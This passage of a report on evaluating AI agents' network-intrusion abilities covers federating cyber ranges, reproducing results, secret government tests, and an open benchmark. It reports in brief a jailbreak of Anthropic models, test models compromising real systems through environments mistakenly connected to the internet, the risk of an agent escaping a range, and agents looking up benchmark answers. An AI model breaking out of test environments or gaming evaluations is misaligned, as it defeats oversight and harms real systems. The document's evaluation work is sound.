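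CRATE has the best evidence that a range can repeat attacks, and its researchers publish enough data for outsiders to check their calculations. Outsiders still cannot repeat the experiments exactly, because the network used in the defender study is not public either. CRATE's methods and KYPO's files would work well together in a new series of tests.

### What an institute in a smaller country could do

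An AI safety institute with time on a range like CRATE could start with the existing snapshots, simulated users and monitoring, without waiting for a full exercise. Almroth and Gustafsson's *CRATE Exercise Control* reports that FOI normally needs two to six months to plan an exercise, but part of that time goes into learning objectives and tasks for the participants, which an AI agent doesn't need.

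Lore could provide the simple automated check that should come before any AI test. If it takes over nearly every machine within three hours, as it did in the comparison of attack tools, the engineers would have to remove the easy routes and have human testers confirm that a harder one remains. Running a scripted attack along that route at the start of each day would show whether the network still works.

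The four copies in FOI's experiment contained 224 machines in total, the same number as seven copies of the office network. With seven copies running at once and an hour between runs, the 29 runs in the office test plan would need five rounds, or about 15 days if every run lasted the full 72 hours. If only 42 per cent of the runs were usable, as a cautious reading of the defender study suggests, the test would take about a month.

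The institute would have to add a link to the model, complete logs of the agent's decisions, and automatic rules for stopping a run. CRATE already keeps Lore's log on a part of the range that the defenders cannot reach, and the agent's log could be stored there too. The institute would also need a few experienced attackers, on staff or on loan, and a written agreement with the range about which results the institute may publish. Access to unreleased models may be harder to get, since developers have less reason to offer it to a small country. The institute could still test released models with their safeguards on.

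CRATE's monitoring, simulated office workers and experienced exercise staff would probably be more useful for tests with defenders than for repeating AISI's attack tests. The institute could test the same AI agent against no defender, a fixed automated defender and a small group of people, and measure how long each defender takes to notice it and how much the defence disrupts services. It could also run Lore against the same network to see whether the AI agent is harder to stop than existing automated tools.

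## Connecting ranges across allies and European institutions

Two AI safety institutes can check each other's results without connecting their ranges if they exchange the files that describe a network and each builds its own copy. European governments and researchers have spent almost ten years on closer forms of cooperation, mainly because a large exercise can outgrow one national range. An AI intrusion test seldom does, since four copies of the 30-host office network fit on one large server.

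### Three levels of federation

Federation means linking separately owned ranges so that they can share scenarios or run one event together. The table lists its three levels, each requiring more trust than the one above it.

| Level | Partners share | Main requirements | Use in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario files | The description of a network and its weaknesses | A format that both ranges can build from | Repeating a test elsewhere |
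| Common catalogue | Range time, equipment and staff | Current data on capacity, and contracts | Finding a spare test bed or rare equipment |
| Live network | Running machines at several sites | Secure links, accounts, clocks and scoring | Attacks that cross between specialised networks |

Virág, Čegan and colleagues (2021) found in *The Current State of The Art and Future of European Cyber Range Ecosystem* that scenarios worked only on the platform they were made for, so partners had to use the same platform to exchange them. A newer format, EDL-FG, puts a scenario's machines, planned events and scoring into one structured text file. Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACTING* that software can check this file for missing or wrongly typed entries. The check cannot show that a planted weakness works on both ranges, so each partner would still have to test it.

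Some scenario description languages specify only the properties a network should have. *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (Costa, Russo and Armando, 2020) presents one, with software that checks the description and then builds a matching network. Many different networks could match a loose description, which is useful for variety but not for replication. Institutes that want identical networks should also exchange the finished disk images.

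*ECHO Federated Cyber Range* (Oikonomou, Mengidis and colleagues, 2021) describes a common catalogue that works like a booking service. A small program on each range reports what the range can do and how much capacity is free. A customer describes the event, and a broker program looks for a suitable range or combination of ranges. Once the customer and the providers agree, the broker reserves the machines and later signals each range to start its part. Staff at each range still do some of the work by hand. Someone testing AI intrusion would also want the catalogue to list reset times and whether a range permits a link to an outside model.

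*A live network* needs the most preparation. Partners have to decide who checks users' identities, and *Federated Cyber Range challenges* (Nicodème, 2020) distinguishes central from distributed systems for doing so. One stolen administrator's account could open every range in a central system, while a distributed system requires each range to trust the others' checks. In either case, an AI agent should have its own account so that the logs distinguish its actions from people's.

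The ranges also need secure links. Virág and colleagues consider dedicated cables the fastest option but too expensive for commercial ranges, so they prefer to run VPN tunnels through existing connections. Linking every range directly to every other takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 tunnels for *N* ranges, or 45 for ten ranges, but a well-planned scenario needs fewer.

The type of tunnel between ranges affects which attacks are possible. ECHO's tunnels forward traffic between networks, as a router does, but do not carry the local broadcasts that some password-stealing techniques rely on. Engineers should therefore connect the ranges at a point where a real company would have a router. Every 2,000 kilometres of cable also adds about 20 milliseconds to each reply, so an agent that checks 10,000 addresses one at a time over that distance would take over three minutes longer.

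Connected ranges also need synchronized clocks. If one range's clock is two seconds slow, the combined log may show an alarm before the attack that set it off.

Agreeing on scoring is harder than agreeing on the time. Christou and colleagues' platform collects data at each range and combines them centrally, using measures such as how long a trainee took or whether they completed a task. One measure compares the trainee's commands, in order, with a model solution. That would be a poor measure for an AI agent, which would lose points for finding a new route.

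### The European Defence Agency's federation

The European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps EU states develop military capabilities together, started its Cyber Ranges Federation project in May 2017. According to EDA's *Cyber Ranges Federation Project reaches new milestone* (2018), 11 states took part. The Netherlands led the first phase, which produced requirements and a draft architecture, and Finland led the next.

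The partners demonstrated the connected ranges in a live exercise in Helsinki in November 2019. EDA's *Cyber Ranges Federation Project* (2021) lists only eight participating states, and the Netherlands is no longer among them. By then the project had started work on a language for describing exercises, a shared scoring service, and a business case for AI in exercises. No AI test from this work appears to be public.

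A project also called Cyber Ranges Federation began in November 2021 under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), the EU's framework for joint defence projects. One of its criteria for success is a permanent federation that people use. PESCO's *Cyber Ranges Federation* (2024) reported no deliverables. PESCO's *Cyber Ranges Federation (CRF)* (2025) listed an international community, knowledge sharing, contact with related projects and support for funding applications, but still no permanent network. The project was due for completion in 2026.

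Slovenia and Croatia made faster progress by themselves. They had the idea of joining their ranges in late 2023, and by July 2025 they had completed a two-day exercise in which a mixed team defended an energy network from both countries. GOV.SI's *Presentation of the Slovenian-Croatian Federation of Cyber Training Facilities* (2025) says that users had the same experience as on a single range. This is the organisers' own account and includes no measurements. Both ranges also use SimSpace's platform, so the exercise did not require translating between different systems.

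### What remained of the EU research pilots

In 2019 the EU began funding four research pilots, ECHO, CONCORDIA, CyberSec4Europe and SPARTA, to try out a European network of cybersecurity centres. Ranges were only part of their work.

ECHO went furthest towards a live federation. It built the catalogue and broker described above, and its partners designed an energy exercise across three companies' ranges. Four VPN machines were enough to connect the ranges. The project's final report, on the EU's research results database CORDIS, lists seven demonstrations of ECHO's products and puts the federated range at level 8 on the EU's nine-level scale of technology readiness. Level 8 means that the system is complete and qualified, but it does not show that customers used the range.

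Some of ECHO's work continued in ACTING, the project behind EDL-FG. Christou and colleagues describe three training scenarios on the new platform, including an attack on satellite navigation that affects ships, but leave systematic measurements to future work. Belgium's Royal Military Academy gives 30 November 2026 as the project's end date, so those measurements may need new funding.

CONCORDIA's main contribution to ranges was the open-source release of KYPO. CyberSec4Europe wrote a specification for connecting ranges and tried it in an online exercise in January 2021. Jamk reports that participants had to join from their home countries because of the pandemic, which made the exercise a useful test of remote access. CyberSec4Europe also produced Cyber Sandbox Creator, KYPO's desktop counterpart. SPARTA contributed to this area mostly through joint work with the other pilots, including the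 survey by Virág and colleagues.

The open programs seem to have survived the end of funding better than the shared services, probably because users can run them without a partner's staff. EDA, ECHO, CONCORDIA and ACTING all worked on common formats for describing scenarios, but none of these formats appears to have become a general standard.

Newer projects are trying again to connect ranges. The Federated Advanced Cyber-physical Test range (FACT) is the most relevant to testing, because its purpose is to find weaknesses in military equipment. The EU pays about €26.9 million of its €29.7 million cost, according to the European Commission's *Federated Advanced Cyber physical Test range* (2023). By April 2025 it had a complete design and a first proof of concept (Terma's *The FACT Project Consortium Completes its Third End User Conference*). CITADEL Range, which CR14 coordinates, will run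 until spring 2029 and includes another common language. CybExer lists AI attackers and defenders among its planned tools.

### The CAGE challenges

Government researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States cooperated in a simpler way, by organising the CAGE challenges, in which teams train software defenders on a simulated network. They worked through The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research agreement among the five countries. The simulation runs on CybORG, a program that researchers can download.

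The early CAGE challenges used a small network. The fourth, CAGE 4, has a company network with several segments and five cooperating defenders, each of which sees only part of the network. A game lasts 500 steps, during which the defenders can restore machines, block connections or set up decoys.

Sharing a program removed most of the requirements of a live network. Nobody needed an account on another country's range or approval for a link, and there were no clocks to synchronise because the simulation counts steps. Every team also used the same scoring. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, could therefore test AI attackers against what they considered the strongest published defender for CAGE 4. They also cite an earlier comparison on the same simulation, in which teams of language models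 scored −2,547 as defenders and teams trained by reinforcement learning scored −493 (higher is better).

CAGE 4 is a simulation, so it is less realistic than a range with real machines. An attacker chooses an action such as "exploit" from a list, and the program works out the result. CybORG can also run actions on virtual machines, but CAGE 4 doesn't use that feature. When FOI's researchers moved defenders from a simulation to CRATE, isolating a machine also cut off its alarms, which had not happened in the simulation.

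Shaikh and colleagues found that language models working alone failed to sustain an attack through several stages. The models they tested had at most 70 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence about the far stronger models that broke into Zero Energy. A strong score on CAGE 4, like one on MITRE's simulated network, would be evidence only of planning. A shared simulation is therefore most useful for comparing training methods cheaply before testing the best agents on a range.

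### Two institutes, one agent and different results

Suppose two institutes build the office network from the same files and run the same agent 29 times each. The agent succeeds 24 times at Institute A and 13 times at Institute B. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one comparison in a hundred, so the institutes should look for a cause. A result of 20 against 15 would not justify that search, because chance could easily explain it.

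*A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description Generation and Execution* names reproducibility as one of the main unsolved problems of cyber ranges. Results from AI tests can disagree for even more reasons, because the agent can differ as well as the network.

| Possible cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | One institute counts stopped runs as failures | Each scores the other's logs |
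| Model | The developer changes the version or its safeguards | Both use one fixed version in the same week |
| Agent's tools | One scanning tool is newer | Exchange the agent's complete disk image |
| Network | A software update closes a planted route | Run one scripted attack on both ranges and compare disk images |
| Hardware | Overloaded servers delay replies | Repeat the runs with fewer copies on each server |
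| Link to the model | Interruptions use up the time limit | Compare waiting times and tokens used |

The institutes should start with the checks that need no new runs. If rescoring the logs and comparing versions does not explain the gap, they can exchange agents. Each institute packs up its agent with all its tools and settings, and the other runs it on its own range. The results might look like this:

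| | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from Institute A | 24 of 29 | 14 of 29 |
| Agent from Institute B | 23 of 29 | 13 of 29 |

Both agents do well on Range A and badly on Range B, so the cause lies in the ranges or their links to the model. If one agent had done well on both ranges and the other badly on both, the institutes would compare prompts, tools and model settings. If only one of the four combinations had given a different result, the cause would probably be an interaction between agent and range, such as a scanning tool with a short time limit running on a slow network.

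Institute A then sends its finished disk images to Institute B. The agent still succeeds in only 13 of 29 runs, so a difference in installed software is unlikely to be the cause. When Institute B puts half as many copies on each server, the agent succeeds 24 times. Overloaded servers are the most likely cause, and Institute B should correct its original result.

Exchanging agents takes 58 extra runs, which would cost about $9,700 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy. The institutes could save some of this by running the scripted attack on fully loaded servers before the first scored run.

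The institutes can also agree on a wrong result. If the shared files contain an unintended shortcut, like the router error in Zero Energy, both institutes will reproduce it and overestimate the agent. At least one partner should examine the network independently to find such errors. To learn how the agent performs on office networks in general, the partners need to test it on networks by different designers.

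### Gains and risks of sharing

Sharing could make this variety affordable. If the specialist work for each new network costs $200,000, a set of 17 costs $3.4 million. Five institutes could split the bill, paying $680,000 each, and would also get designs from several teams.

But every partner that holds the files could leak them. If each of five institutes had a 2 per cent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10 per cent. A leaked solution could end up in a model's training data and make later scores meaningless. The partners can put different names and documents into each copy to trace a leak. Each partner can also keep a few networks private. A model that does much better on the shared networks than on equally hard private ones may have seen the solutions.

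A live link between ranges adds the risk that an agent escapes from the least secure range and reaches the others. An agent with access to several sites could also cause damage before the partners agree on who should stop it. Exchanging files instead avoids both problems, although the receiving institute should open them on an isolated machine.

The law can restrict what ranges share, even among allies. EU and US export controls cover some software for creating or controlling intrusion tools, with exceptions for work such as reporting vulnerabilities. A description of an office network may be easy to share, but an agent's logs could contain a working attack on a widely used product, so the partners need to decide in advance who checks the logs and who informs the manufacturer. The AI developer must also agree, because permission for one institute to test an unreleased model may not extend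 to a foreign partner. Classified scenarios need separate agreements between governments.

For most AI tests, the institutes should exchange files and keep their ranges separate. A shared catalogue is worthwhile when a partner has equipment that would be expensive to copy, such as a set of industrial controllers. The tester can then send the agent to that partner's range and run the whole test there. A live link between ranges makes sense only if the attack must cross networks that no single partner can host.

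## Checking results that are secret

Institutes can repeat each other's tests only if their governments let them share the files. A government may instead announce whether a model can break into networks but keep the scenario, logs and scoring classified.

Secrecy has already caused confusion about one test. In 2026, American intelligence agencies ran Anthropic's Mythos model against their own classified systems. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that, according to General Rudd, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) contrasts this with the account of an unnamed official, who told the Associated Press only that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified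 US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that the official added that the model might not have been able to exploit them in that time.

Finding a flaw is only one step of an intrusion, so the two accounts describe very different abilities. Outsiders cannot tell which is right, because neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published the test results.

### What an outsider cannot check

Suppose a government announces that a new model "cannot break into a well-defended network" and publishes nothing else. An outsider then cannot check:

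- whether the network had a way in at all;
- how many runs the testers made;
- which version of the model they used, and with what tools, time limit, token budget and safeguards;
- where the agent started and what it knew about the network;
- which runs the testers discarded as invalid, and whether they knew the outcomes when they did so.

If the government announces that the model *can* break in, the outsider also needs to know whether a simple script could have done the same, and whether anyone helped the agent.

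The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part in the American process for testing frontier models, so a model without a public warning may have passed or may never have been tested. The process also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The lack of a warning about an open model is therefore no evidence that it would pass.

### The case for secrecy

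Classification is a legal status. Only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may see classified material, and disclosing it can be a crime. Confidentiality is weaker and more flexible, because the owner decides not to publish the material or shares it under a contract, which an uncleared engineer or a foreign institute can sign.

The June 2026 order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework for developers, which the White House withheld anyway. An official explained in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government need not share a document with the public merely because it is unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then its secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies,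 as Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

The argument for classifying test results rests on three premises, and each supports a different amount of secrecy.

Published scenarios can enter training data. To prevent this, the tester only has to keep the scenario and its solution private, which a contract can achieve. AISI published detailed results from The Last Ones without releasing the network. In July, NIST announced an evaluation programme that will grade models on "exclusive data" (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Classification may not prevent the leak, because if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives everything the agent sees. The tester then needs a promise that nobody will train on that data.

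Tests on a copy of a real network can reveal weaknesses in the real one. If Mythos found a route into an intelligence agency's systems, publishing it would help the next intruder, so classification is clearly justified. A fictional company's network has no such secret, though its machines may run a real product with an unknown flaw. The tester can handle that in the usual way, by telling the manufacturer and waiting for a fix before publishing.

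*Detailed results help attackers.* Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) raises the concern that published benchmarks could show malicious actors how to evaluate or improve their own systems. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) is otherwise critical of the order but accepts a related reason for secrecy, that adversaries could work out from the benchmark which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Both points apply to the tasks and the logs, which may contain working attacks, but much less to the totals. A criminal who reads that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs learns that the model is good at hacking, but not how to get past its safeguards or repeat the attack.

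| Material | Protection it needs |
|---|---|
| Copy of a real government network | Classification |
| An intelligence agency's own techniques or knowledge of foreign systems | Classification |
| Fictional scenario and its solution | Confidentiality until the tester retires it |
| Unrepaired flaw in a commercial product | Confidentiality until the repair |
| Full logs with working attacks | Confidentiality, with an edited version later |
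| Model version, runs, successes, budget, starting position and known faults | Usually none |

The last row has an exception when the target is a real classified system, because even the success rate shows how vulnerable the system is. A government that wants to inform the public about a model should therefore publish results from tests on a fictional network.

### The case against secrecy

Secrecy makes errors harder to catch. The NSA's director has authority over the American standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this arrangement leaves no outside party with the technical expertise to find mistakes.

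Test set-ups contain mistakes. AISI's Zero Energy range had a faulty router, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes test environments mistakenly connected to the internet. In both cases the organisations found the error themselves, but publishing it let readers correct their view of the results. AISI's readers, for example, learned that the agents had effectively started inside the network. Sometimes outsiders find the problem. Nobody outside the contest could have calculated that an idle machine would have come third without DARPA's data from 2016.

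An agency that keeps its results secret can also easily publish only the ones that suit it. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 30 per cent of runs, and the agency tests it in batches of three. Each batch has a 34 per cent chance of containing no successes. After five batches, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one contains no successes. The agency could publish only that batch and truthfully say that the model failed in all three runs.

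There is some reason to worry that the US government publishes test results selectively. In June, officials told CAISI, NIST's testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 23 July, CAISI and AISI nevertheless published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's hacking skills, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One report does not prove selective publication, but if the government released results for Chinese models and withheld those for American ones, readers could not compare the two.

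*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, contains a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd supports the NSA's role but argues that open findings help later researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks.

Developers may learn little from a secret test. The order tells officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it sets no deadline or minimum content and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer might therefore learn that its model crossed the threshold but not which ability was responsible. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the secret criteria.

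A dispute in June shows how evidence helps a developer respond to a finding. The government had restricted two Anthropic models over a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of the problem, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. But the company had also reviewed a demonstration of the technique, and it replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic could make that comparison only because it had seen the demonstration, though the government may still have had good reasons for the restriction.

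Other countries have the least information for checking secret results. Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. Close allies may see more through their intelligence agencies, but in August it was unclear whether any foreign government could get early access to models under the framework. Ropes & Gray says that developers outside the United States may face objections at home if they submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

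### Summaries and cleared reviewers

The Pentagon's operational test office publishes summaries of its findings and keeps sensitive details in restricted documents. Its public statement that there was too little data to judge Cyber Command's set of systems was useful, although it revealed no weakness. An AI tester could do the same. For the plan's office network, a summary might read:

Version 3.1 of the model reached the goal in 0 of 29 valid runs. Two other runs were invalid because a server failed. Each run had 72 hours and 200 million tokens and began from an ordinary user's account. No one defended the network, and human testers had confirmed a route to the goal.

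An outsider can calculate from this summary that the success rate on this network is probably below 10 per cent. A statement such as "The model cannot break in" would not allow that calculation. The summary reveals nothing about the route, but readers have to trust that it agrees with the restricted annex.

Cleared reviewers can check secret results. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision.

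These centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because under the proposal the Defense Department would choose them, and the NSA is part of that department. To make the review more than a formality, the reviewers should choose which logs to read, score them without seeing the official scores, and publish at least whether the two sets of scores agree. They still could not publish any classified reasons, so the public would have to trust the reviewers as well as the official scorers.

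### Committing to a test plan before the run

A cryptographic commitment lets a tester fix a text in advance without showing it to anyone. DARPA used this method to protect its scoring formula in 2016. A more detailed version lets the tester reveal some lines of a plan and keep the others secret.

The one-page plan for the office network has 16 lines. The tester would proceed as follows:

1. For each line *mᵢ*, draw a long random number *rᵢ*, called a salt.
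2. Join the salt and the line, and calculate their hash with a standard function such as SHA-256: *hᵢ* = SHA-256(*rᵢ* ‖ *mᵢ*). The sign ‖ means that one text follows the other.
3. Join the 16 hashes in order and hash the result: *H* = SHA-256(*h₁* ‖ *h₂* ‖ … ‖ *h₁₆*).
4. Publish *H*, a test number and a date for opening the commitment, all before the first run.
5. After each run, publish a salted hash of the complete log.
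6. On the opening date, publish the text and salts of the lines on stopping rules, runs and pass criteria, together with the hashes of the other 13 lines.

Anyone can now hash the three open lines, put those hashes in their places among the other 13, and recalculate *H*. If it matches the published value, the tester has not changed any of the 16 lines. A cleared reviewer can check the secret lines in the same way.

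The salts prevent outsiders from checking guesses. Without them, an outsider who suspected that a secret line read "72 hours" or "96 hours" could hash both versions and see which one matched. With a salt of 256 random bits, the outsider would also have to guess the salt, which is practically impossible.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 2 of 29 runs. The plan says one success confirms the claim, but officials who would prefer to call the model harmless now say the plan required five. Their altered version would not match the committed hash, because changing even one character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

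Even with the commitment, officials could report no successes when there were two. The hashes of the logs make a false report riskier, because a reviewer who receives all 29 logs can tell whether anyone has altered or replaced one since its hash was published. The hashes cannot show that a log was accurate when the tester hashed it. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the reviewer can compare the logs with the developer's own record of requests.

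A dishonest tester could also commit to several plans and reveal only the most convenient one, but a public register with one numbered entry per test would expose this. If the tester did the runs first and wrote the plan afterwards, the developer's record of when the runs took place would show it. Even an honest commitment shows only that the plan was fixed in advance, not that it was a good plan.

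### A matching open scenario

A government can also build an unclassified network with the same kinds of weaknesses as the classified one and run the same models on both. It can then publish everything about the open network and let cleared reviewers check how well the two sets of results agree. If five models rank in the same order on both, the match is unlikely to be chance, because five models can be ranked in 120 ways. Outsiders could then use results from the open network as a rough guide to results on the secret one.

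Results from the open and secret networks may agree for one model but not for the next. The next model may have been trained on data about the open network, or the secret network may have a defence that only the first model can overcome. The government therefore has to repeat the comparison from time to time and pay for two networks.

Existing open material could reduce the cost. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a public set of tests from Fudan University in Shanghai. One part has 8 company-like networks with 156 internal hosts. Of these, 43 lie on an attack route and 113 are decoys, so the agent has to decide where to spend its time. The other part has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of these, 18 were previously unknown, 56 were publicly known, and the researchers added the other 36.

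An agent proves that it controls a machine on the networks by leaving a marker file there, and a program checks for the files. Some machines count only if the file is in a folder that requires administrator rights. A few networks have antivirus software, or an AI defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins.

Liu and colleagues tested six models, each with a programming agent such as Codex or Claude Code. Each task allowed at most two hours, with up to 500 steps on a network and 150 on a web application. The table shows the average share of targets solved over three attempts. The hints listed specific weaknesses on the networks and gave the address and type of each flaw in the web applications.

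| Model | Networks, no hints | Networks, hints | Web, no hints | Web, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 46% | 16% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 30% | 15% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12% | 16% | 8% | 21% |
| GLM 5.1 | 11% | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 6% | 13% | 3% | 10% |

Agents often took over a machine but failed to search it for passwords that would have opened the next one, and they repeatedly set off decoys. But GPT-5.5 found a flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, that was previously unknown and not part of the test. These scores are for models from the first half of 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy show how quickly such scores go out of date. The tests also leave out Windows domains, phishing and cloud accounts, so they would need a lot of extra work to serve as the open counterpart of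 a typical office network.

The code and data are public, so another institute can run a new model on the same networks and examine the scoring program. A reader can also check some details from the paper alone. For example, it reports that 12 attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 ended in refusals and do not count in its rates. The single-attempt rates on the networks are all multiples of 1/41, although the paper lists 43 hosts on attack routes. The reason may be harmless, such as two hosts that do not count towards the score, and an outsider can look for it in the code. If the test were classified, outsiders would not know about the mismatch.

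Publishing the tests also exposes them to contamination. Future models may train on the networks and their solutions. Agents can download extra tools during a run, so a later agent might also look up the answers. Liu and colleagues do not report a test for contamination. The release probably did not affect their own scores, since they must have run most of the tests before it, but the models could already have read about the 56 known flaws.

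A criminal group could also use the material to train its own agent, because the software resets the networks and scores each attempt automatically. This is the strongest form of Campus Technology's concern. The researchers limited another danger by reporting unknown flaws to the developers of the affected software before including them, and in some cases waiting for a fix.

To test a new model on the networks, a tester should block the agent's internet access and make private variants with different passwords, addresses and weaknesses. Human testers can check that the variants are about as hard as the originals. If they are, a large gap between the agent's scores on the originals and the variants would suggest contamination.
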